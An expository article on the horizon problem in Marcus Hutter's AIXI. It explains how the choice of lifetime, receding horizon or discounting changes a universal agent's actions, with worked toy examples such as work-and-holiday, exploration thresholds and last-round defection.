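# The horizon problem in AIXI: choosing how far ahead a universal agent plans

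## What AIXI is and where its lifetime enters

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and acts to maximize its expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The name is AIξ written without the Greek letter, where ξ stands for the probabilities the agent uses to predict what will happen to it. No computer can carry out the definition exactly, but researchers use it as a standard, proving theorems about it and writing programs that approximate it.

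How much reward an agent can expect depends on how far ahead it counts. AIXI's formula adds up rewards from the present to some last moment, but the rest of the definition does not specify that moment, so someone has to choose it. The horizon problem is how to choose this moment or do without one.

### Cycles, environments and the mixture ξ

The agent and environment take turns. In cycle k, the agent performs an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept e_k, made up of an observation o_k and a reward r_k. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. In earlier papers, he used y for actions and x for percepts. The reward is a number, and it can be scarce. In chess, for example, it could be +1 for a win, -1 for a loss, and 0 at all other times. A percept may depend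 on the whole history of actions and percepts up to that point, but not on future actions.

The true environment, μ, gives the probability of each possible percept given any history and next action. An agent that knows μ has nothing left to learn and only needs to plan. Hutter's AIμ is the agent that knows μ and chooses actions to maximize its expected sum of rewards over its lifetime.

Outside textbook problems nobody can hand the agent μ. Hutter's solution is to let it consider every computable environment at once. Take all programs that could play the environment's part by reading actions and printing percepts, and give a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^(-ℓ(q)). A program of 10 bits then weighs 1/1024, and one of 20 bits about a millionth. The universal mixture ξ assigns to a series of percepts the total weight of the programs that would have produced it:

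ξ(e_1 … e_k | a_1 … a_k) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q that answer a_1 … a_k with e_1 … e_k

AIXI needs no separate learning mechanism. When the agent receives a percept, every program that would have printed something else drops out of the sum, and the weights of the remaining programs determine the next prediction. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) writes ξ as a weighted sum over probabilistic environments instead of programs, and defines AIXI as the optimal policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) in that mixture. If the weights decrease with complexity as Hutter's do, the two forms of ξ agree up to a constant factor.

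The probabilities that ξ assigns to the next reward can add up to less than 1, which matters for the lifetime. Suppose the programs that fit the history so far have a total weight of 0.010. For a given next action, those that go on to print a reward of 1 have a total weight of 0.006, and those that print a reward of 0 have a total weight of 0.003. The remaining 0.001 belongs to programs that stop or compute forever without printing anything more. The predicted probabilities are then 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure.

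### The formula, and a tree of two cycles

AIXI is AIμ with ξ put in place of μ. For an agent with lifetime m, its action in cycle k is

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{e_k} max_{a_{k+1}} Σ_{e_{k+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(e_k … e_m | history, a_k … a_m)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ(…) is the probability that the percepts e_k to e_m will follow if the agent, after its actual history, performs the actions a_k to a_m. The bracket holds the total reward the agent would then receive from now until cycle m. The sum over e_m averages over the percepts of the last cycle, and the maximum over a_m selects the best last action for each history that might precede it. The same two steps repeat for each earlier cycle back to the present, where "arg max" returns the action that achieves the maximum instead of the maximum itself. This alternation of averages and maxima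 is the expectimax procedure.

A small example shows the order of the calculation. It has two actions, left and right, two possible rewards, 0 and 1, no observations, and a lifetime of m = 2. The probabilities are invented, and the agent knows them, so this is AIμ. In cycle 1, left gives reward 1 with probability 0.6 and right does so with probability 0.5. How each action is rewarded in cycle 2 depends on what happened in cycle 1.

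| Action in cycle 1 | Reward in cycle 1 (probability) | Left pays in cycle 2 | Right pays in cycle 2 | Best second action | Total to carry back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 (0.6) | 0.3 | 0.2 | left | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| left | 0 (0.4) | 0.1 | 0.4 | right | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| right | 1 (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | left | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| right | 0 (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.6 | right | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |

The agent starts its calculation with cycle 2. In each row, it picks the better second action and adds that action's expected reward to the reward from cycle 1. It then uses these totals to compare the first actions. Left is worth 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.94, and right is worth 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.25. The agent goes right, although left is more likely to give a reward in cycle 1.

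The maxima must be inside the averages because the second action may depend on the first percept. An agent that had to choose both actions in advance could get at most 1.05, by going right first and then in either direction. The other 0.20 comes from choosing left after a reward and right after no reward.

### Why the calculation needs a last cycle

Every number in the table's final column depends on the unstated assumption that nothing after cycle 2 counts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, makes this assumption explicit by setting the value of everything after cycle m to zero and working backwards. If the lifetime were 3, the entries for cycle 2 would no longer be final, since each would also have to include the best that the agent could do in cycle 3. The tree would grow from 16 complete histories to 64, and the calculation would start at cycle 3. Without a last cycle,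 the calculation has nowhere to start, so the innermost maximum, on which all the others depend, never gets a value.

The rule that links one cycle to the next does not determine the values without the starting zero. Under this rule, the value of a history is the highest expected sum of the next reward and the value of what follows that any available action gives. In an environment that never gives a reward, the rule still holds in every cycle if the start and every history that begins with left have value 7, and every history that begins with right has value 0. An agent using these values would go left, even though neither action leads to any reward. Setting the value after some cycle m to zero forces all these values to zero.

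The sum of rewards can also become infinite if the lifetime is endless. Suppose left gives a reward of 1 in every cycle and right gives 1 in every tenth. Over 1,000 cycles, left totals 1,000 and right totals 100. Over an endless lifetime both totals are infinite, so the formula ranks them equal. Hutter writes that he made the lifetime finite mainly because the limit m → ∞ might not exist, not to keep the calculation computable. His standing assumptions therefore include a finite horizon, along with finitely many actions and percepts and bounded, nonnegative rewards.

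The difficulty also arises in versions of AIXI that don't use a reward sum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets the agent maximise other utility functions, defined on whole histories that may be finite or infinite. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, it has to require the utility function to be continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility, however much they differ later. A reward sum that stops at cycle m meets this condition because nothing after m can change it. An endless sum of unweighted rewards does not meet it and may not even be finite.

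### Three devices that are easy to confuse

The lifetime m in the formula is a fixed cycle number, the last cycle the agent plans for. Hutter also allows the last planned cycle to change with the current cycle k, and then writes it m_k. The horizon h_k = m_k - k + 1 is the number of cycles the agent takes into account in cycle k. With a fixed lifetime, the horizon shrinks by one each cycle until only the present reward is left. With a constant horizon h, called a receding horizon, the last planned cycle moves forward by one each cycle.

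Rewards can also be weighted, which changes how much each one counts without setting where the sum ends. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives a classical AIXI formula that uses both a lifetime and weights. The sum stops at lifetime m, and each reward is multiplied by a factor that shrinks geometrically with its distance from the present. Weights that shrink fast enough can also make a final cycle unnecessary, because they keep the sum finite even when it has infinitely many terms.

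| Device | Bracket in cycle 3 | Bracket in cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 10 | r_3 + … + r_10 | r_4 + … + r_10 |
| Receding horizon, h = 8 | r_3 + … + r_10 | r_4 + … + r_11 |
| Weights γ_k = 1/2^k, no last cycle | r_3/8 + r_4/16 + … | r_4/16 + r_5/32 + … |

In cycle 3, the agent with lifetime 10 and the agent with horizon 8 solve the same problem. In cycle 4 their problems differ, because only the agent with horizon 8 includes r_11 in its sum of rewards. This matters because each agent carries out only the first action of its plan and then replans. Hutter notes that for a fixed m, the actions chosen this way match those of the single policy that is best for the whole life. When m_k changes, the policy computed in cycle k+1 can differ from the one computed in cycle k, even if the agent knows μ and has learned nothing new in between.

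A fixed lifetime is a simple case of weighting, in which rewards get weight 1 up to cycle m and weight 0 afterwards. No single list of weights, one for each cycle, reproduces the receding horizon, because the reward r_11 would need weight 0 when the agent plans in cycle 3 and weight 1 when it plans in cycle 4.

### How Hutter stated the problem

The formula leaves few choices open. One is the universal Turing machine, the idealised general-purpose computer that runs the programs, because program lengths depend on it. In the first paper, from 2000, Hutter called this dependence slight, but later work has found otherwise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour. The sets of possible actions and percepts are also open, though Hutter expected them to introduce no bias as long as they were simple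 enough. He wrote that the agent is uniquely defined apart from the horizon, m_k, and "unimportant details", and he called the choice of horizon the model's "only significant arbitrariness".

He kept to this position. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000), a shorter account from December of that year, adds that ideally one would set m = ∞, but that several subtleties rule out at least a naive limit. The longer exposition, dated January 2003 and printed in 2007, repeats both of the first paper's statements almost word for word. Its abstract also calls the theory "parameter-free", which is true only if m_k is not counted as a parameter. By 2012 Hutter was stipulating the horizon. He wrote that AIXI's actions are completely determined once the action and percept spaces, a reasonable machine and "any large finite lifetime m" are fixed. This is correct as a definition,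 but it gives no reason to prefer one large m to another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a specified time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions.

Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He wrote that it might be of marginal importance, provided that m_k is large enough and has a short description, such as 2^(2^16), or that it could turn out to be a central topic for AIXI or for planning in any AI system. This doubt ends the discussion of the horizon in both the first paper and the text printed in 2007. The later text reuses the earlier wording, so it is not a fresh assessment, but it does show that he did not consider the question settled in the intervening years.

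Hutter's example, m_k = 2^(2^16), has 19,729 digits, whereas the lifetime he had in mind elsewhere in the same texts was around 2^32 cycles, or about 4.3 billion. An agent with this m_k would plan towards a last cycle that it has no prospect of reaching. Hutter offered the number only "for instance", which does no harm if the choice of horizon is marginal, but if the choice is central, the number needs an argument to support it.

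## How the chosen lifetime changes what the agent does

The two-cycle tree of left and right shows that the lifetime can decide an action. With m = 2, the agent goes right in cycle 1. With m = 1, only the first reward counts, so the agent goes left for 0.6 rather than right for 0.5. It knows the environment fully in both cases, and only m differs.

Hutter used two other small environments to show how far this effect can go. In both of them the agent knows μ, so anything odd in its behaviour comes from the lifetime and not from ignorance. (For an agent that has to learn μ, the lifetime also governs how much exploring is worthwhile.)

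### A bonus that grows while the agent waits

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) describes an agent that can either wait or claim a reward in each cycle. Waiting earns nothing. The agent's first claim, made in cycle k, earns (k-1)/k, and the agent receives no reward after that. The first claim therefore earns 0 in cycle 1, 1/2 in cycle 2, and 0.9 in cycle 10.

When m = 5, we can find the agent's best policy by working backwards. If the agent reaches cycle 5 without having claimed, it gets 4/5 by claiming or nothing by waiting, so it claims. In cycle 4 it can get 3/4 now or 4/5 one cycle later, so it waits. Claiming in cycles 3, 2 and 1 would earn 2/3, 1/2 and 0, all less than 4/5, so it waits in those cycles too. By the same reasoning, the best cycle to claim for any m is cycle m, for a reward of (m-1)/m. Agents with lifetimes 5 and 6 therefore both wait for four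 cycles, but in cycle 5 the first claims and the second keeps waiting.

As Hutter points out, a plain sum of rewards does not depend on when the rewards come. An agent with a lifetime of 100 cycles could get 0.98 by claiming in cycle 50, but it waits another 50 cycles for an extra 0.01. An agent with a longer lifetime waits longer, and one with no last cycle would never claim.

### Work now, holiday later

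The other, older environment appears in Hutter's first paper, from 2000, and again with a correction in the text printed in 2007. In every cycle the agent either works, for no reward, or takes a holiday. After s consecutive cycles of work, each of the next s² holiday cycles gives a reward of 1. One cycle of work therefore allows one rewarded holiday cycle, three allow nine, and ten allow a hundred. A holiday cycle without enough work before it gives no reward.

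With a lifetime of m, the best plan is to work for the first s cycles and rest for all the others, where s + s² = m. To see why, let w be the total number of cycles the agent works. It earns no reward while working, so its total reward is at most m - w. The total is also at most w², because each run of work earns at most the square of its length, and the squares of the lengths never add up to more than the square of their sum. The first limit falls as w grows and the second rises, so the highest possible total is where they meet, at w + w² = m. The agent reaches that total only by doing all the work in one run at the start.

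For m = 12, this gives three cycles of work and nine of holiday, for a total reward of 9. Alternating two cycles of work with four of holiday earns 8 over the same 12 cycles, or two thirds of m. For m = 110, the agent works for ten cycles and earns 100. When no whole number of work cycles fits m exactly, the agent compares the two nearest. With m = 15, for example, it works for four cycles and uses 11 of the 16 holiday cycles it has earned.

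Solving s + s² = m for s gives

s = √(m + 1/4) - 1/2, total reward = m - s = m + 1/2 - √(m + 1/4)

The 2007 version of Hutter's text is the better source for these formulas because it gives the correct total reward. The 2000 paper gives √(m + 1/4) - 1/2 as the highest possible total reward, but that is the number of working cycles. For m = 12, the expression equals 3, while the agent earns 9.

The formal definition in both texts contains a second slip. It states that a holiday in cycle k earns reward if, for some l, the agent worked in every cycle from k - l - √l to k - l. Here l is the number of cycles since the work ended, and √l, rounded up if necessary, is the number of cycles of work needed for a holiday of that length. But this stretch contains √l + 1 cycles, one too many. In cycle 12, with l = 9, it runs from cycle 0 to cycle 3, and there is no cycle 0. Under the literal definition,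 three cycles of work would earn only four cycles of rewarded holiday, which contradicts the totals in the same paragraph. Starting the stretch one cycle later, at k - l - √l + 1, corrects the error.

The effect of m is easiest to see in a single decision. Suppose the agent has worked in cycles 1 to 3 and must now choose its action for cycle 4. For each choice, the table shows the highest total reward the agent can still get over its whole life.

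| Lifetime m | Best total if it rests in cycle 4 | Best total if it works in cycle 4 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 8 | rest |
| 20 | 14 | 16 | work |
| 110 | 97 | 100 | work |

The 97 comes from finishing the nine-cycle holiday, working another ten cycles and resting for the remaining 88. Resting in cycle 4 interrupts the work, so the agent needs 13 working cycles in total instead of ten. Working and resting tie at m = 13 and m = 14, and working is strictly better from m = 15 on. Up to this point the agents have had the same history in the same known environment.

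AIXI does not know the rule, but Hutter expects it to discover the rule after trying both actions for a while and then behave like AIμ, because the simplest programs that fit the history dominate ξ. He does not prove this. He regards this behaviour as exactly what we want from the agent when m is finite, and that seems right if m is correct.

### Planning for the wrong lifetime

Now suppose m is wrong. An agent that planned for 110 cycles works for the first ten. If its operator stops it after 12, it has had two cycles of holiday and earned 2, whereas an agent that planned for 12 would have earned 9. If the operator stops it after ten or fewer, it has earned nothing.

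Showing the effect of the opposite mistake, choosing too short a lifetime, requires an extra assumption, because the formula does not define what an agent with lifetime 12 does in cycle 13. The assumption in the next table is that the operator restarts the agent with a new lifetime of the same length whenever the previous one ends.

| Lifetime planned for | Earned if stopped after 12 | Earned if stopped after 20 | Earned if stopped after 110 |
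|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 14 | 81 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | 86 |
| 110 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

An agent that plans for too long a life loses the reward from exactly the extra cycles it works, provided it lives long enough to finish the work. If it plans for 110 cycles but lives for only 12, it works for ten cycles when three were needed, and loses 7 of a possible 9. If it plans for 12 but lives for 110, it loses more, 19, but still collects 81 of a possible 100. Most of that 81 comes from the restarts. If nobody restarted the agent and it earned nothing more after cycle 12, it would have 9.

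A wrong lifetime can do much more harm in the growing-bonus example, but only if it is too long. An agent that plans for 100 cycles but stops after 99 gets nothing, because it was waiting to claim the bonus in the 100th. If it plans for 10 cycles and turns out to have 100, it gets 0.9, which is only 0.09 less than the 0.99 it could have had by waiting.

A large lifetime m can be a risky choice. In the work-and-holiday environment, an agent with Hutter's example lifetime of 2^(2^16) would work for about 2^32768 (a 9,865-digit number) cycles before its first holiday. If its operator stopped it after 2^32 cycles, Hutter's other figure, it would have earned nothing. If it had planned for 2^32 cycles instead, it would have worked for 65,536 of them and spent more than 99.99% of its life on paid holiday.

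### Predicting a sequence, where any lifetime will do

There are also problems in which m has no influence on the agent's actions. The simplest is predicting a sequence of bits from a source whose probabilities the agent knows. The agent's action in each cycle is a guess at the next bit, and its reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.7. After a 1, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9, and after a 0, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.6. With m = 1, the agent guesses 1, which is worth 0.7, while guessing 0 is worth 0.3. With m = 2, it also counts cycle 2, where its best guess is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. This adds 0.81 to the value of each first guess, so guessing 1 is worth 1.51 and guessing 0 is worth 1.11. Guessing 1 is still better by 0.4.

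The second cycle is worth the same after either guess, because the guess affects neither the source nor what the agent learns. The agent can always work out the bit from its reward, which is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong. Adding more cycles therefore adds the same amount to both totals, and Hutter proves by induction that this holds for every source and every m. The greedy agent, which looks only at the next reward, is therefore optimal. Its expected total over m cycles is m minus the expected number of wrong guesses, so a longer lifetime changes that total without changing how the agent guesses.

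The proof assumes that the agent knows the source. AIXI does not know it, and its mixture ξ includes programs in which a guess affects later rewards. These programs break the symmetry between the two guesses, at least until experience rules them out. Hutter expects AIXI to behave nearly as well as AIμ here, but he proves a narrower result. If the sequence is computable and AIXI plans only one cycle ahead (m_k = k), it makes at most 2^K wrong guesses, up to a constant factor, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. He adds that planning one cycle ahead is not useful as a general setting, because a single choice of m_k has to serve for every kind of problem, and he leaves the analysis of such a choice open.

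### Repeated games and other independent episodes

In most problems an action affects later rewards, but often only for a limited time. A move in one game of chess can decide that game, but it need not affect the next. Hutter calls an environment factorizable if its cycles fall into independent episodes, so that the probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its episodes. The agent's perceptions in an episode then depend only on its actions in that episode.

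In such an environment the agent's expected total from cycle k onwards splits into two parts:

best total from k to m_k = best total from k to the end of the episode + best total from all later episodes

Nothing the agent does now can change the reward from later episodes, so that reward adds the same constant to the value of every available action and cannot affect which one is best. The agent therefore acts as if it planned only to the end of the current episode, provided that its horizon reaches that far. If no episode is longer than l cycles, a horizon of l is always long enough. For example, in an episode that runs from cycle 41 to cycle 50, an agent with a horizon of 10 plans exactly to the end when it is in cycle 41. In cycle 47 it plans six cycles into the next episode, but this doesn't change which action it chooses.

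Suppose the agent goes through the tree of left and right 50 times in a row, with each pass counting as an episode of two cycles. With a horizon of 1, it goes left at the start of each episode and then picks the better second action, for an average reward of 0.94 per episode and 47 in total. With a horizon of 2, it goes right and averages 1.25 per episode, or 62.5 in total. Horizons of 3, 20 and 5,000 lead to the same actions and rewards as a horizon of 2.

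A fixed lifetime that ends in the middle of an episode still changes the agent's behaviour in that last episode. With m = 3, the agent goes left in cycle 3 because its lifetime ends before the second half of the episode. This is the correct choice if m is the agent's true lifetime.

In chess, too short a horizon can be as bad as too long a lifetime is in the growing-bonus example. If the only reward comes at the end of each game, an agent whose horizon stops short of the end expects zero reward from every move, so its tie-breaking rule picks the move. (Hutter suggests taking the first in alphabetical order.) Rewarding the agent for the pieces on the board would let it compare moves, but with a horizon of 1 it would still play very bad chess. Hutter shows that once the horizon covers a whole game, AIμ plays the minimax strategy against a perfect opponent, whatever the exact value of m_k. This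 strategy secures the best result possible against perfect play.

The horizon an agent needs depends on the game. Hutter remarks that five cycles are enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess. Five cycles cover a whole game of tic-tac-toe, since the board has nine squares and no player makes more than five moves.

Games that seem independent can still affect one another when the agent's lifetime is fixed. In a 2000 paper, Hutter considers a series of games of varying length, played until a fixed total number of moves runs out. The rules are the same in every game and no game affects the play in the next, but a long game leaves less time for others. A strong player therefore wants short games so that it can win more of them, and may prefer a quick draw to a slow win, while a weak player prolongs its games to lose fewer.

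The horizon then matters even when it is longer than the longest game. Suppose no game lasts more than ten cycles. In the first game, the agent can force a draw in one cycle or a win in ten. Each later game takes four cycles, and the agent wins with probability 0.4 and otherwise draws. A win is worth 1 and a draw 0.

| Horizon | Total if it plays for the slow win | Total if it takes the quick draw | Choice |
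|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 games × 0.4 = 0.8 | slow win |
| 13 | 1 | 3 games × 0.4 = 1.2 | quick draw |
| 14 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 3 games × 0.4 = 1.2 | slow win |

The agent's choice keeps switching as the horizon grows. It takes the quick draw at horizons of 17, 21 and so on, and plays for the win at the lengths in between, because the better choice depends on whether one more game fits in before the last planned cycle. The two choices never differ in value by more than 0.2, which gives some support to Hutter's judgement that in practice a horizon much longer than the average game should be enough. Hutter did not work this case out numerically.

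### How long an action can take to pay off

In sequence prediction, a guess affects only the reward in the same cycle. In independent episodes of at most l cycles, an action affects rewards at most l - 1 cycles later. In both cases, looking beyond a fixed distance neither helps nor harms the agent's choices.

The two test environments have no such distance. When the agent with lifetime 12 takes its last day of holiday, its reward still depends on the work it did in cycle 1, 11 cycles earlier. For the agent with lifetime 110, the gap is 109 cycles. In the growing-bonus example, too, the first wait brings no reward until cycle m. However long the lifetime, the best plan stretches the delay between action and reward to span it. Hutter describes the work-and-holiday environment as "highly nonlocal in time" and suspects that it violates one of the conditions under which he expects a very large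 m to be harmless, but he does not say which one.

Even when an action has permanent consequences, m may not affect the agent's choice. In Heaven and Hell, another of Hutter's examples, the right first action brings a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, and the wrong one brings 0 forever. An agent that knows which action is right chooses it whether m is 1 or 1,000, because the immediate and distant rewards favour the same action. In the two test environments these rewards conflict. The agent has to give up a reward now to get a larger one later, and m determines whether its planning includes the later reward.

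The choice of m can affect what the agent does even when delays are short. Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, and from cycle 2 on it earns 1 whenever it repeats its previous action and 0 when it switches. Choosing A in cycle 1 adds 0.1, and choosing B in cycle 100 adds 0.5. Each action therefore affects only the rewards in its own cycle and the next. With m = 99, the agent chooses A throughout and earns 98.1, where B throughout would earn 98. Raising m to 100 changes its first action to B, because B throughout now earns 99.5, while A throughout earns 99.1 and starting with A and switching earns at most 98.6.

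Each action in this example directly affects only the current reward and the next, but it also affects which action is best in the next cycle, which affects the one after that, and so on up to cycle 100. Independent episodes break this chain. To show that a given horizon is long enough, one therefore has to show both that rewards follow quickly on actions and that what the agent does now doesn't change its choices beyond that horizon or what they are worth.

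## Setting a known lifetime, and what happens near its end

Sometimes the lifetime is known. An operator may plan to run the agent for exactly 1,000 cycles and not care about anything that happens later. Setting m = 1,000 then makes the agent maximise r_1 + … + r_1000, which is the total reward the operator wants it to maximise. Hutter calls a fixed m correct in this case. He adds that people usually don't know the lifetime in advance, but they do for a benchmark with a set number of steps or a game with a set number of moves.

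With a fixed m, the agent also sticks to its plans. The best plan already includes the best continuation for every percept that might arrive, because a better continuation would have raised the plan's expected total reward, so the agent has no reason to change the plan when it replans.

AIXI keeps to its plans too, even though it learns. The plan it makes in cycle 1 includes a response to each possible percept, and the probabilities on each branch are those ξ will assign once the agent has seen that percept. The agent learns from new evidence which branch it is on, but the plan for that branch stays the same.

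Because the number of cycles left changes, an agent that never departs from its plan can still treat the same opportunity differently in cycle 10 and in cycle 990.

### When an untried action is worth a cycle

Suppose the agent knows an action that always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action, which it has never tried, either always gives a reward of 1, with probability p, or always gives 0. One trial reveals which. The agent has n cycles left, counting the current one, so n = m - k + 1.

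If it stays with the known action, it earns n/2. If it tries the other one and succeeds, it earns 1 in all n cycles. If it fails, it earns nothing in this cycle and 0.5 in each of the remaining n - 1. Trying is therefore better when

p·n + (1 - p)·(n - 1)/2 > n/2

Multiplying by 2 and collecting the terms with p gives p·(n + 1) > 1, or

p > 1/(n + 1)

A failed trial loses 0.5 once, while a successful one gains 0.5 in every remaining cycle. The table shows how the threshold falls as n grows, and the value of each choice when p = 0.05.

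| Cycles left, n | Try only if p exceeds | Value of staying | Value of trying, p = 0.05 | Choice at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | stay |
| 9 | 1/10 | 4.5 | 4.25 | stay |
| 99 | 1/100 | 49.5 | 51.5 | try |
| 1,023 | 1/1,024 | 511.5 | 536.6 | try |

At p = 0.05 the choices tie with 19 cycles left. The advantage of trying the unknown action grows with n, so if it is worth trying, the agent should try it immediately. An agent with m = 100 that has both actions from the start tries the unknown one in cycle 1. If the unknown action only becomes available in cycle 90, the agent has 11 cycles left and never tries it.

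The better the known action, the more cycles must remain for a trial to be worthwhile. If the known action gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the threshold for p becomes 9/(n + 9), so with 99 cycles left p has to exceed 1/12 instead of 1/100.

The calculation also assumes that the agent can go back after a failed trial. If a failed trial instead traps it with reward 0 in every later cycle, trying is worth p·n and staying is worth n/2, so trying is better only if p exceeds 1/2, regardless of n. A longer lifetime therefore makes the agent more willing to experiment only when its mistakes are reversible.

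### The threshold in bits

AIXI gets its probabilities from ξ, which gives a program of K bits the weight 2^(-K). Suppose only one program, of K bits, supports the hypothesis that the untried action yields reward, and let p be its weight. The condition becomes 2^(-K) > 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 2^K, which doubles with each additional bit. The agent tests a 10-bit hypothesis only if at least 1,024 cycles remain (at 1,023 the choices tie), and a 20-bit hypothesis only if at least 1,048,576 remain.

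An agent with a lifetime of 2^32 cycles loses very little of its willingness to experiment until its life is nearly over. It starts out willing to test hypotheses of up to 32 bits. That limit falls to 31 bits halfway through its life, 25 bits when one percent remains, and 9 bits when 1,000 cycles remain.

With Hutter's suggested m = 2^(2^16), or 2^65536, the limit starts at 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes of program, and stays within one bit of that for as long as anyone could run the agent. Planning this far ahead can make the agent earn much less reward. Suppose the agent has a huge stock of untried actions, each of which gives reward 1 forever with probability 2^(-40), independently of the others, and the operator stops the agent after 2^32 cycles. An agent that plans for 2^32 cycles stays with the known action and earns about 2.1 billion. An agent that plans for 2^65536 cycles tries the new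 actions one by one. It has about a 1 in 256 chance of finding one that gives reward before the operator stops it, and if it finds none it earns nothing.

Such a stock of actions fits Hutter's setting, since he assumes far more possible actions and percepts than the agent could try in its lifetime. He also considers environments in which exactly one action is correct, and that action has no short description. Whatever order an agent tries the actions in, some environment of this kind makes it fail about 2^K times, where K is the length of the shortest description of the environment. Finding a K-bit secret by trial and error can therefore take about 2^K attempts. Hutter remarks that an error bound of this size is uninformative for the lifetimes that interest him, because they are much shorter than 2^K.

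Treating p as 2^(-K) is an idealisation. The agent's choice depends on a program's share of the total weight of programs that still fit the history, and this share can be much larger than 2^(-K). If the fitting programs have a total weight of 0.010, a 10-bit program among them has a share of about 0.098, and the agent tests its prediction with 10 cycles left instead of 1,024. Hutter similarly notes that after an informative history, error bounds depend on the length of the environment's description given the history, which may be only a few bits. The weights of programs that predict the same payoff also add up, and other programs may predict a partial payoff or a trap. So 2^K is best taken as a rough guide for hypotheses on which the agent has little evidence.

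### What the agent does in its last cycles

In cycle m, the bracket in the formula contains only r_m, so the agent takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward and ignores any later consequences.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping lands it in a trap that gives a reward of -1 in every later cycle. With n cycles left, jumping at once earns a total of 1 - (n - 1), while waiting until the last cycle to jump earns 1. An agent with m = 10 therefore stays for nine cycles and jumps in the tenth.

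This is the best behaviour if nothing after cycle 10 counts. If the operator then runs the agent for another ten cycles, it loses 1 in each and ends with -9. An agent that had planned for 20 cycles would have ended with 1.

The same reasoning leads an agent to stop maintaining anything that would outlast it. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 10 per cycle. Servicing it reduces that cycle's reward by 2.5, and each skipped service reduces the reward by 1 in all later cycles. With n cycles left, skipping gains 2.5 now and loses n - 1 later, so the agent skips when n is 3 or less. It services the machine in every cycle up to m - 3, receiving 7.5 each time. In the last three cycles it receives 10, 9 and 8, leaving a machine that yields 7. If servicing preserved less of the later reward or took more from the current one, the agent would stop earlier.

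A shortage of time can also make risks worth taking. In another of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a car is stuck in a queue and earns 1 only if it reaches an exit nine places ahead. Waiting in the queue moves it forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.1 it causes a collision that ends the episode. We assume that the car stays where it is in the remaining cases. If the car is one place from the exit with one cycle left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two cycles left, the probability of reaching the exit is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 if the driver waits first, and 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 if the driver overtakes first. The driver should therefore wait, and overtake only if the car is still in the queue in the last cycle.

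### Cooperation with a known last round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does, but in a repeated game it can lead the other player to stop cooperating in later rounds.

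AIμ treats the other player as part of the environment and knows that player's strategy. Suppose the game has ten rounds, and the other player cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because the other player then has no chance to retaliate. It earns 32, against 30 for cooperating throughout.

Suppose the other player foresees this and defects in round 10 whatever happens. Cooperating in round 9 then no longer earns the agent anything in round 10, so it defects from round 9 on and earns 30. Against a player who defects from round 9, it does best to defect from round 8. If both players repeat this reasoning for each earlier round, they defect from the first round and earn 10 each, instead of the 30 each they would have earned by always cooperating.

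Cooperation breaks down in every round only if each player expects the other to reason backwards from the last one, and AIXI has no such assumption built in. It predicts other players from the history, as it predicts everything else. Once it has learned the payoffs, a known lifetime m gives it a reason to defect in the last round. Whether it defects earlier depends on what it expects the other player to do.

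After cycle m, the sum in the formula is empty, so all actions tie at value 0. If the machine keeps running, the alphabetical tie-breaking rule makes it repeat the same action indefinitely, even if that action is harmful and another would earn reward. An operator who fixes m also has to decide what to do after cycle m, such as switch the agent off or give it a new lifetime.

### Why the agent has to know how much time is left

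In the Last Moment problem, the safe state looks the same in cycles 1 and 10, but the best action differs. An agent that chooses based only on what it currently sees must act the same way in both. If it jumps whenever it is in the safe state, it jumps in cycle 1 and ends with -8. Its best rule is never to jump.

Pardo and colleagues treat the remaining time as part of the environment's state. A task with a limit of T steps is like a stack of T copies of the same environment, in which each action moves the agent to the next copy. The value of a situation then depends partly on the number of steps left. If the limit never varies, the agent only needs to count the steps that have passed.

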